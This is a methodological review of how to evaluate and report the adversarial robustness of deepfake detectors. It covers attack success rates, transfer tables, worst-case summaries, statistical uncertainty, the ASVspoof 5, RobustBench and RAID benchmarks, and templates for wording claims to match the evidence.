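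Both the EER and the error rates at a fixed threshold are useful. If the EER is low but the detector makes many errors at the fixed threshold, a better threshold might solve the problem, as it did for SSL-AASIST in Lee's audit. If the EER is high, no threshold makes both error rates low. For attacks on a deployed detector, the errors at the fixed threshold matter most. Mamede and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on validation images and kept it for all tests, with and without attacks.

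### Clean errors and the direction of the error

The attack success rate leaves out the errors that a detector makes without any attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the relation between the two for image classifiers:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The formula counts every input that the classifier got wrong before the attack as still wrong afterwards.

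Suppose detector A catches 95% of unaltered fakes and an attack succeeds on 20% of those, while detector B catches 60% and the attack succeeds on 10% of those. Under attack, A catches 95% × 0.8 = 76% of all fakes and B catches 60% × 0.9 = 54%. B would rank as more robust by attack success rate alone, although it misses nearly twice as many fakes under attack. The two success rates are also measured on different fakes, and the ones B catches are probably easier. Evaluators can check this by also comparing success rates on the fakes that both detectors catch when unaltered.

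Errors on clean inputs matter even more when judging a defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

A detector can accept a fake, which lets a fraudster into an account, or reject genuine speech, which locks out a customer. *When Voices Deceive* (Schäfer and Ludwig, 2025) found that the same type of attack can cause either error, depending on the detector. Malafide filters made an LCNN and a detector called SpecRNet accept fakes. The filters made RawNet3 and a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST reject genuine speech, though both still recognised fakes. An EER does not distinguish between these two errors. An evaluation that applied the filters only to fakes, at a fixed threshold, would have found little wrong with RawNet3 or the wav2vec 2.0 detector.

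Pooling the two directions also makes the result depend on the test set's mix of real and fake inputs. If an attack gets 10% of fakes labeled real and 50% of real inputs labeled fake, the pooled success rate is 30% on a balanced set but 14% on a set with 90% fakes. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem. Even when an attack alters only fakes, a paper should report the share of unaltered real inputs that the detector rejects alongside the attack's success rate, because any attack on a detector that rejects everything would have a success rate of 0%.

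### Three sources and ten inputs

Suppose an evaluator tunes an attack on three source detectors and applies it to ten inputs that the target classifies correctly. A tick means that the altered input fools the target.

| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | 20% |
| B | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 30% |
| C | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 20% |
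| At least one | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 60% |

The same ticks give three different summaries, and each describes a different attacker.

| Summary | Value | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over sources | 23% | Picks a source at random |
| Best single source | 30% | Knows which source works best overall and uses it for every input |
| Per-input worst case | 60% | Can try all three on each input and keep whichever works |

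In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) argued for reporting the per-input worst case, which counts an input as an error if any attack succeeds on it, and named the technique "attack bundling". Papers at the time often listed the error rate under each attack and took the largest. Goodfellow showed that this can greatly understate the worst case. If each of n attacks succeeds on a different one of n inputs, the largest error rate is only 1/n, while the per-input worst case is 100%.

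Some attackers cannot achieve the per-input worst case. Goodfellow notes that a service might ban an account that submits many variants, and that a detector with random components may give a different verdict when the same input is submitted again. An attacker with a copy of the detector can avoid the ban by testing variants privately, if there is time. The per-input worst case is therefore the right figure for judging whether a detector is safe against a capable attacker, while the mean is closer to what a poorly informed attacker would achieve.

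The worst case also grows with the number of sources. If each of 60 sources independently fools the target on 5% of inputs, at least one source fools it on 95% of inputs (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The gap between average and worst case was nearly as large in the sixty-detector study, where the same AutoAttack images gave an average of 7.2% and a worst case of 91.9%. Papers that report a worst case should therefore state the pool size. The noise control should also get the same number of tries, so a pool of 60 altered versions should be compared with 60 random draws per input.

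### Several targets and the full table

Combining results over targets raises a similar problem. If an attack succeeds on 5%, 10% and 90% of inputs against three detectors, the mean is 35% and the worst is 90%. The mean is the expected success rate against a target drawn at random from these three, but none of the three rates is close to 35%. The mean also depends on which detectors are included. Replacing the third detector with one like the first would lower it to about 7% without making any detector more robust.

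The 90% is the figure to use for a claim that a defence works on all three detectors. It does not show how common such failures are, so it is useful to also report the number of detectors above a stated limit. Someone who operates the second detector needs only that detector's figure, 10%.

It is best to publish the full table, with a row for every source, a column for every target and the white-box results on the diagonal. Readers have different questions, and the full table lets them calculate whichever mean they need, which a single published mean would not. Mamede and colleagues published the results for all 3,600 pairs for each of their two attacks. A table that large is hard to read and makes it easy to pick out a flattering figure afterwards, so researchers should choose their main summary before seeing the results.

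Even the full table does not determine the per-input worst case. With success rates of 20%, 30% and 20%, the worst case could be anywhere from 30%, if the successes overlap as much as possible, to 70%, if they do not overlap at all. Calculating it requires the verdict on every altered input. For Mamede and colleagues, that would be 60 × 60 × 2,000 = 7.2 million yes-or-no results per attack, which fit in less than a megabyte. They also released their 240,000 altered images, so others can repeat the tests or add targets.

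### Eleven training strategies on five image detectors

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) show how much the choice of summary can matter. They tested adversarial training on five detectors of manipulated faces, all trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset. Xception is a standard convolutional network, UCF and RECCE detect spatial traces of forgery, and SPSL and SRM use frequency information.

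The attacks were the one-step FGSM, a four-step PGD, and FPBA, which combines spatial and frequency changes. None changed a pixel value by more than 9/255. The "DUMB" in the title stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, three ways an attacker's set-up can differ from the defender's. Serrano and colleagues kept the classes balanced and varied the other two.

The table shows average success rates over the five detectors before any adversarial training. "Unfamiliar" images come from Celeb-DF-V2, which contains a type of face swap that was not in the detectors' training data.

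| Source and target | Images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | Familiar | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Different design | Familiar | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% | 68.7% |
| Same design | Unfamiliar | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Different design | Unfamiliar | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 55.8% |

Serrano and colleagues then retrained every detector with eleven strategies, each using 80% unaltered and 20% attacked images. Seven strategies used one, two or all three attacks tuned on the detector's own design. The other four used one attack or all three, tuned on all five designs. Retraining did little harm to performance on unaltered images. In the results they report, the average AUC on familiar images was 95.4% before retraining and between 94.3% and 95.5% afterward, while the average on unfamiliar images rose slightly.

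On familiar images, training on all three attacks lowered the mean attack success rate in the same-design case from 85.7% to 1.1%. This is not evidence of white-box robustness, because the attacker tuned the test images on the detectors as they were before retraining, and nobody attacked the retrained detectors directly. By the definitions used here, these are transfer attacks from an undefended copy.

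The most informative test used an attack that had been left out of training. The table compares attack success rates before and after retraining when the source and target models have the same design.

| Trained on | Tested with | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and FGSM | FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 45.5% → 64.1% |
| PGD and FPBA | FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 48.4% → 55.5% |
| FGSM and FPBA | PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 65.1% → 68.1% |

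Training on two attacks helped considerably against the third on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, however, the success rate rose in all three cases, whether or not the source also had a different design. Testing only on familiar images would not have revealed this increase.

### A mitigation rate with mixed baselines

To summarise the benefit of each strategy, Serrano and colleagues use the attack mitigation rate:

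mitigation = (success before training − success after training) / success before training.

A positive rate should mean that attacks succeed less often after adversarial training. Several of the published rates for unfamiliar images are positive even though the mean success rate rose, and others are negative even though it fell. The table gives the same-design case, where the mean success rate before training was 53.0%. Its last column is recalculated from the means.

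| Training attack | Tuned on | Mean success after training | Published mitigation | Recalculated mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Own design | 58.4% | +10.3% | −10.2% |
| PGD | All designs | 55.7% | +14.4% | −5.1% |
| FGSM | Own design | 66.1% | −36.6% | −24.7% |
| FGSM | All designs | 58.8% | −21.5% | −10.9% |
| FPBA | Own design | 47.5% | −4.4% | +10.4% |
| FPBA | All designs | 49.5% | −8.8% | +6.6% |

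One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated a mitigation rate for each detector and averaged the rates, which can give a positive figure even when the mean success rate rises. If training lowers the success rate from 10% to 2% on one detector and raises it from 80% to 100% on another, the mitigation rates are +80% and −25%, which average +27.5%, but the mean success rate rises from 45% to 51%. The paper doesn't give separate results for each detector on unfamiliar images, so readers can't test this explanation directly.

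A simpler explanation is that the rates for single-attack training compare the success of that one attack before training with the mean success of all three attacks afterwards. For PGD, (65.1 − 58.4)/65.1 gives the published +10.3%. The same calculation reproduces all 24 published rates for single-attack training, on familiar and unfamiliar images, to within about 0.1 points. Averaged ratios would be very unlikely to match this calculation so closely by chance.

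PGD is the strongest of the three attacks, so its high starting point makes training on PGD look better than it was. FPBA is the weakest in this case, so training on it looks worse than it was. With a consistent baseline, PGD training made the detectors more vulnerable on unfamiliar images, and FPBA training made them somewhat less vulnerable. The paper's broader conclusion that adversarial training helps much less on unfamiliar data and can do harm still holds.

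The paper does not explain the mixed baselines, and one of its mitigation figures contradicts its success rates. For detectors trained on all three attacks from all designs and tested on unfamiliar images with a source of a different design, it reports a mitigation of +2.0%, although mean attack success rose from 55.8% to 57.0%. A starting value of about 58.1% would account for the +2.0%, but the paper reports no such value.

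The success rate also depends on which images are counted. Serrano and colleagues define it over all attacked images, including those the detector had already misclassified. This could explain why, in the same-design case before retraining, the success rate of PGD drops from 99.6% on familiar images to 65.1% on unfamiliar ones, even though the source and target appear to be the same network. If the detector had been wrong on 35% of the images beforehand and the attack reversed every verdict, the rate would be 65%, even though every correct verdict had become an error. The paper does not give error rates on the unaltered images, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

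The mitigation rate comes from *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), which excludes inputs misclassified before the attack. The paper's more than 130,000 evaluations on ordinary image classifiers show another problem with ratios. About a fifth of the mitigation rates were negative, and 72.5% of those involved attacks that had succeeded on no more than about 20% of inputs before training. Because the rate divides the change in attack success by the success rate before training, a rise from 2% to 4% gives −100%, while a rise from 90% to 92% gives only −2.2%, although both add two points. The paper cuts off all values below −100% and leaves the weakest attacks out of its main comparisons. Reporting the success rates before and after training avoids the problem, because readers can then calculate either the ratio or the difference.

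### Many inputs do not make up for few detectors

The results for individual detectors in the same paper show how uncertain an average can be. After the five detectors were trained on FGSM, PGD succeeded against them on 53.8%, 51.8%, 67.6%, 7.9% and 72.0% of familiar images, a mean of 50.6%. If each detector had faced 10,000 images and the images were the only source of uncertainty, the 95% interval would be about half a percentage point either side of the mean.

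That interval applies only to these five trained detectors. An interval for detectors in general must reflect the spread between detectors, which has a standard deviation of 25.4 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 11.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 82%. Testing on more images would hardly narrow it. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the five detectors are not a random sample.

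Tables of sources and targets need extra care, because each detector appears in many cells. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, every detector takes part in 118 of the 3,540 pairs, 59 times as source and 59 times as target. One unusual detector can affect all of its pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers therefore used a method called the jackknife. They removed one detector with all its pairs, recalculated the result, put the detector back and repeated this for each of the others. With G detectors, the standard error is

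SE = √[ (G − 1)/G × Σ (result without detector g − average of these results)² ].

For the three targets at 5%, 10% and 90%, leaving out each in turn gives means of 50%, 47.5% and 7.5%. Their average is 35%, and the formula gives a standard error of 27.5 points. The separate means also show that the overall mean depends almost entirely on the third detector.

Repeated training adds another layer. *When Stillness Looks Fake*, the video study with three training runs per condition, combines the two sources of uncertainty as

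SE² = V + s²/3,

where V is the variance due to the choice of test inputs and s is the standard deviation between runs. For a 95% interval, *When Stillness Looks Fake* uses a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which means multiplying the standard error by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The larger factor allows for the fact that three runs give only a rough estimate of s. With the 4.1 points that Alavi measured between seeds under attack, three runs would leave an uncertainty of about ±10 points even with unlimited test data.

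A small spread between three runs can also be luck. When Lysikova and colleagues trained AASIST3 with the standard objective, the average EERs of the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With the added objective that barely changed the training, the standard deviation was 14.0 points. *From Spectrograms to Shallow Speech SSL* (2026) resamples training runs as well as test examples but calls the resulting intervals exploratory because there are only three runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses six seeds and still describes its estimates of how many seeds a comparison needs as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

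The same study's rule for comparing two single runs is that the difference should exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds, which is 11.4 points for Alavi's detectors.

Large tables also allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. In 19 independent tests with no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Mamede and colleagues ran 19 tests and corrected for this with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 19, the next by 18 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) applied the same correction when comparing speech detectors' EERs averaged over several training runs.

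Correcting for multiple tests can change a conclusion, as it does for one of the 19 tests. Under AutoAttack, attacks from Transformers to convolutional networks succeeded 2.3 points less often than attacks in the other direction (95% interval −4.5 to −0.1). Taken alone, this difference would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. Twelve of the other tests had smaller p-values, so Holm's procedure multiplies this one by 7, which gives 0.28. The study therefore has no good evidence that transfer is stronger in one direction. The published intervals are not corrected, so a reader who checked only whether they include zero would have concluded otherwise.

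Showing that a particular detector can be fooled requires no such correction, because each success in a per-input worst case is an altered input that anyone with the detector can retest.

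## What do current benchmarks and standards ask for, and what should a claim state?

Public benchmarks compare many detectors, but none of the three discussed here requires someone who proposes a defence to test it on more than one detector. ASVspoof 5 is the latest in the series of speech challenges that produced the ASVspoof 2019 dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers hardened against attack. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) covers machine-written text and is unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name.

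| | ASVspoof 5 | RobustBench | RAID (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entrant submits | One score per recording | One trained classifier | One verdict or score per text |
| Attacks | Speech generators and filters tuned on other systems | AutoAttack, run directly on each classifier | Eleven kinds of edit, made without knowledge of any detector |
| Main figure | Lowest weighted error cost over all thresholds | Accuracy under attack within a fixed budget | Share of machine-written text caught when 5% of human text is flagged |
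| Detector variety required of entrants | None | None | None |

### ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and the first results. Wang, Delgado and colleagues followed it in 2026 with two longer papers under the same main title, one on the database and one on the entries of 53 teams.

In earlier editions, the organisers checked only that the fakes fooled speaker verification. This time they also gave the contributors who made the fakes three "surrogate" detectors: AASIST, RawNet2 and an LCNN with LFCC features. A contributor could submit up to 500 fakes, see the error rates, adjust the speech generator and try again. The surrogates stood in for the entrants' own detectors, which contributors, like real attackers, could not see. Contributors made only modest use of the surrogates. The database paper documents three cases, in which two contributors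 kept the version of their generator that best fooled speaker verification and one kept the version that best fooled the detectors.

The test set also contains adversarial attacks for the first time in the series, and they make up seven of its sixteen attack types. Three are Malafide filters, three are Malacopula filters (which target speaker verification), and one combines the two. The organisers tuned the three Malafide filters on AASIST, so they are transfer attacks against any other design.

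One of these filters raised the EER of the organisers' AASIST from 16.4% to 50.0% and that of their RawNet2 from 22.6% to 57.6%. Entries with pretrained encoders were much less affected by the adversarial attacks than entries without them. But in the original Malafide study, filters tuned on AASIST hardly affected SSL-AASIST, while filters tuned on SSL-AASIST degraded it considerably more. A good result for an encoder-based entry is therefore evidence that it resists filters tuned on a very different detector, but its resistance to filters tuned on its own encoder is unknown.

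The organisers gave two reasons for no longer using the EER as the main figure. A detector in service needs a threshold fixed in advance, and the two kinds of error do not matter equally. The new figure comes from a weighted sum, the detection cost function:

DCF(τ) = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted).

The organisers assume that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech, and that 5% of speech is fake. This gives β = (1 × 0.95)/(10 × 0.05) = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, and lower is better. The ranking uses minDCF, the lowest cost at any threshold. minDCF accounts for the unequal costs, but finding the best threshold requires the test labels, so the organisers also report the cost at a preset threshold of −ln 1.9 (about −0.64). The table shows the three leading entries in the open condition, which allowed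 pretrained encoders.

| Entry | minDCF | Cost at the preset threshold | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 0.075 | 1.000 | 2.6% |
| T36 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 3.4% |
| T27 | 0.094 | 0.138 | 3.4% |

The winning entry, T45, produced only scores between 0 and 1, so it accepted every fake at the preset threshold of −0.64. A standard conversion of the scores fixes most of this problem without changing minDCF. T27, in third place, had the lowest detection cost of all the open entries at the preset threshold. A claim based on the ranking alone would omit these results. In the results paper, Wang and colleagues say that future editions may adopt main metrics that take calibration into account.

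The variety of detectors in the challenge depends on who enters. All five leading open entries used the encoders wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, and each combined between two and six detectors. "The detector" in a claim about a challenge entry may therefore be an ensemble. Wang and colleagues warn that front ends and back ends are becoming homogeneous. They also tested four of the five leading open entries on a sample from ASVspoof 5 and on five other collections of speech. The EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on the ASVspoof 5 sample, but between 10% and 27% on the other collections, with one exception at 6.9%.

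Reproducing the attacks is difficult. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists partly undisclosed attack pipelines among the dataset's limitations. The organisers published the recordings but withhold the protocols for generating attacks on ethical grounds, though researchers can request the protocols by email. Anyone can therefore test a new detector on the same fakes, but making equivalent attacks against a different source detector takes more effort.

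### RobustBench

RobustBench comes closest to the direct attacks that a robustness claim needs. Its organisers run AutoAttack on every submitted classifier within a fixed budget, such as 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10's small photographs. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so the result is a per-input worst case over the four. Images misclassified without an attack also count as errors, and the ranking shows accuracy on unaltered images in a separate column.

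Another column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured under attack, including attacks designed for that defence. Croce and colleagues also added a warning for when the gradient-free component lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box components have finished. They based it on a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack that restarted the gradient-free search 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

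New entries need a public paper and a trained model that the organisers can check. The classifier must also have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation while classifying. These restrictions keep out defences that merely make standard attacks fail. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may also bias the ranking, since some randomised defences may be genuinely useful. It would be accurate to describe the top entry as "the best of the eligible classifiers".

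No rule requires a defence to work on a second architecture. When the 2021 version of the paper appeared, every model in the downloadable collection was a variant of ResNet or WideResNet, although the organisers welcomed other architectures. A defence could therefore top the ranking with a single trained network.

Croce and colleagues give stricter advice to people who propose attacks, recommending that they compare attacks on several models. Researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and some attacks may have overfitted to them. On one of these defences, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points of accuracy. The same argument applies to defences, which can overfit to the network their developers used.

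### The RAID benchmark for text

*RAID* tests twelve detectors chosen for variety. Four are language models retrained to recognise machine-written text (neural detectors), four compute a statistic from another model's word probabilities, and four are commercial products. The eleven edits, including misspellings, paraphrases and look-alike letters, represent an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt, so the benchmark does not measure how the detectors would respond to a direct attack.

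Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of the human-written texts, because wrongly accusing someone of using a machine is harmful. This makes the detectors easier to compare than an EER would, but the threshold is set using labelled texts from the benchmark and might flag a different share of human texts from elsewhere. They could not get the false-positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial product, below 16.9%, so its accuracy is not comparable with the others'.

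The results on unedited text show that one detector of each type would not have been enough:

| Type | Lowest share caught | Highest share caught | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 44.8% | 70.9% | 57.9% |
| Based on word probabilities | 35.0% | 79.6% | 62.7% |
| Commercial | 65.5% (ZeroGPT) | 85.0% | 72.0% |

The averages for the three detector types differ by at most 14 points, while detectors based on word probabilities differ from one another by up to 45 points. A comparison using one detector per type could therefore have ranked the types in almost any order.

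The public ranking separates detectors by whether their developers say they trained on the benchmark. The organisers also keep the labels of 10% of the data secret. Both measures would be appropriate for an evaluation suite for deepfake detectors, where developers are just as tempted to train on the published attacks.

### ISO/IEC 30107-3 and the NIST taxonomy

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing and reporting in the international standard on biometric attack detection. Its most relevant practice here is reporting errors separately for each type of attack. This matters because errors can vary widely between attacks. In the ASVspoof 5 database paper, the AASIST baseline had an overall EER of 29.1%, but its EER was 8.9% on fakes from XTTS, a recent speech generator, and 60.0% on fakes from MaryTTS, an older program that joins short pieces of recorded speech.

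Reporting an error rate for each attack does not remove the need for several detectors, because those rates describe one system and another system's hardest attack may be different. MaryTTS was the hardest attack for the better half of the entries that used only the challenge's own training data. In the open condition, where most of the leading entries had pretrained encoders, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks and another generator, YourTTS, was the hardest.

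The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by properties such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST issued it in March 2025 and a corrected file in April, and its publication page notes a further error in June. The OECD's catalogue entry for the taxonomy (2026), updated in May 2026, still lists this edition.

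According to NIST's summary, the document is meant to establish a common language that other standards and practice guides can build on. It can help researchers describe an attacker precisely, which matters because "black-box" has two meanings in this field. But the taxonomy doesn't provide a test plan, so using its terms correctly is no evidence that a study tested enough detectors.

### A template for one detector

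The template below covers a study of one detector. The last column gives example entries for the test in which Panariello and colleagues attacked SSL-AASIST directly with Malafide filters.

| Item | What to state | SSL-AASIST in the Malafide study |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Design, and whether it is fixed, frozen or fine-tuned | wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, fine-tuned |
| Back end | Design and size | Graph attention and pooling; size not stated |
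| Pretraining | Data and task, and any overlap with the test speech | Speech from outside ASVspoof; overlap not discussed |
| Training data | Datasets and the speech generators in them | ASVspoof 2019 LA, generators A01 to A06 |
| Checkpoint | How the developers chose it, and where to get it | Rule not stated; the detector's code is public |
| Seeds | Number of training runs, and the spread between them | Not stated |
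| Threshold | Its value, and the data used to set it | None for the reported results, which are EERs |
| Attack access | What the attacker could see, what the attack was tuned on, and signs that it worked properly | Full access to the detector; one filter per speech generator, tuned on half of the fakes |
| Budget | The limit, and the measured size of the change in the final recording | Filter lengths from 65 to 4,097 coefficients; no numerical limit on distortion |
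| Controls | Random changes of equal size, ordinary processing, and genuine speech treated in the same way | No random filters; genuine speech left unfiltered |

The filters certainly raised this detector's EER. Because of the gaps, though, a reader cannot tell how much of the increase random filters would have caused, or whether a retrained copy would have done better or worse.

Pretraining should have its own row because an encoder's pretraining data may include the test speech. The ASVspoof 5 rules exclude any encoder pretrained on speakers or recordings from the evaluation set. Encoders trained on LibriSpeech are allowed, but those trained on LibriLight are not, since it contains some of the evaluation speakers. Both collections are audiobooks, so describing an encoder as "pretrained on audiobooks" would not show whether it is allowed.

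With the table complete, the conclusion can follow a fixed form:

> One trained copy of [detector], at [threshold] on [data], accepted [a%] of fakes before the attack and [b%] after it, and rejected [c%] of genuine inputs. The attacker had [access] and stayed within [budget]. With random changes of the same size, the detector accepted [d%] of fakes. The study tested no other detector.

If the study repeated the training, the percentages become averages over the runs, with the spread beside them. Someone shortening the text for an abstract is most likely to cut the last sentence, which prevents readers from applying the result to other designs.

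A complete template does not make an attack strong, but it gives readers the information they need to notice a weak one.

### What a suite adds

A study of several detectors needs the same table for each of them, plus five further items.

- **Selection rule:** which detectors were candidates, how the team chose among them, what error rate on unaltered inputs a detector had to meet, and whether the team settled all this before seeing any attack results.
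- **Groups:** which detectors share an encoder, pretraining data or training data. An ensemble counts as one target, with its members listed.
- **Source-by-target table:** the success of every attack on every target, with direct attacks on the diagonal and the verdict on each input in a separate file.
- **Worst target:** its name and result, and the number of detectors above a limit chosen in advance.
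- **Detectors left out:** every candidate that the team dropped, with the reason, and every kind of front end that the suite lacks.

The source-by-target table should also mark which detectors were trained to resist attacks. Croce and colleagues found that altered images made using classifiers trained this way transferred poorly to ordinary classifiers, while those made using ordinary classifiers transferred well to both kinds. If all the sources in a table were trained to resist attacks, ordinary targets would look safer than they are.

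Listing omitted detectors matters most when the reason for omitting one is related to the result. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers because standard attacks work badly on them. A team that omitted a detector for the same reason would be removing the cases where its results are least reliable, which may be sensible as long as readers know.

The conclusion then has this form:

> Of [n] detectors chosen by [rule], [k] had an attack success rate above [limit]. The highest rate was [x%], for [name]. The suite covered [kinds of front end] and included no [missing kinds].

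### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table shows how far a claim about a defence can go, assuming that the defence did well in every test.

| Detectors tested | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One | "The defence protected this AASIST model against the attacks we ran." | "The defence makes AASIST robust." |
| Several with the same front end | "It protected all four XLS-R detectors that we tested." | "It protects speech detectors." |
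| Several with different front ends, under transfer attacks only | "Attacks tuned on AASIST did little damage to the six defended detectors." | "The six detectors are robust." |
| Several with different front ends, all attacked directly | "It reduced the damage from direct attacks on all six detectors, which had three kinds of front end." | "It works for any detector." |

Even the last row supports the word "robust" only with a stated attack and budget. A fitting claim uses the past tense and gives the number of detectors tested. A claim in the present tense with a bare plural, such as "detectors with pretrained encoders are robust", also covers detectors that nobody has tested, including future ones.

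Claims of weakness need less evidence than claims of robustness. One successful attack supports "this detector can be fooled", and successful attacks on six out of six detectors support "all six detectors we tested can be fooled". "Speech detectors are vulnerable" is still a generalisation, but it is less risky because few undefended detectors have survived a competent direct attack.

The adversarial results of the encoder-based entries in ASVspoof 5 belong in the third row of this scale. Many teams with different back ends took part, but the Malafide filters came from a single source detector. More entries would make the result more reliable but would not move it into the fourth row.

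### Rewriting a claim from the Malafide paper

Panariello and colleagues conclude in their abstract that integrated systems with self-supervised detectors are "more robust, under both black-box and white-box settings". These systems combine a deepfake detector with speaker verification. The sentence is in the present tense and the plural, and it mentions no dataset or attack.

Panariello and colleagues compared one such system, built on SSL-AASIST, with one built on AASIST and one built on RawNet2. When the filters were tuned on each system's own detector, the SSL-AASIST system had by far the lowest EER. This supports the white-box half of the sentence for these three systems.

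Transfer attacks, the black-box half of the claim, worked against RawNet2 but not against AASIST. When the filters were tuned on another detector, the EER was between 4.0% and 6.9% for RawNet2 and 1.5% for SSL-AASIST. For AASIST it was 0.8%, lower than its 1.2% with no attack.

The choice of filter length also limits the claim. All the results for combined systems come from filters with 257 coefficients, the length that did the most damage on average across the systems. For SSL-AASIST on its own, however, 257 was the least damaging of the seven lengths. Longer filters distort the voice more, so speaker verification might have caught those fakes anyway, but the paper gives no combined results for them. Even in the "white-box" attack, the attacker tuned the filters only on the detector, without using the speaker verification system.

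A version that covers what was tested could read:

On ASVspoof 2019 LA, when filters of 257 coefficients were tuned directly on the detector, the combined system had an EER of 1.6% with SSL-AASIST, 7.0% with RawNet2 and 11.2% with AASIST. When the filters were tuned on other detectors, the system with SSL-AASIST did better than the one with RawNet2 but worse than the one with AASIST. The study tested one system of each kind and did not tune filters on the speaker verification part.

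This is too long for most abstracts, but a shorter version is possible:

> One combined system, with a wav2vec 2.0 detector, withstood directly tuned filters better than two systems with sinc-based detectors.

That is only two words longer than the original sentence. It drops the black-box claim, which the results only partly support, and makes clear how many systems the comparison involved.

The original wording would need evidence from direct attacks on several combined systems with different pretrained encoders, using filters tuned on both parts of each system. Panariello and colleagues suggest that such attacks might expose weaknesses even in systems with self-supervised detectors. ASVspoof 5 offers some support. Among the open-condition entries that combined detection with speaker verification, the easiest adversarial attack to detect was a Malafide filter alone, and the hardest was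 the same filter followed by one aimed at speaker verification. But the Malafide filter was again tuned on AASIST, so these entries did not face a direct attack on their own detectors either.
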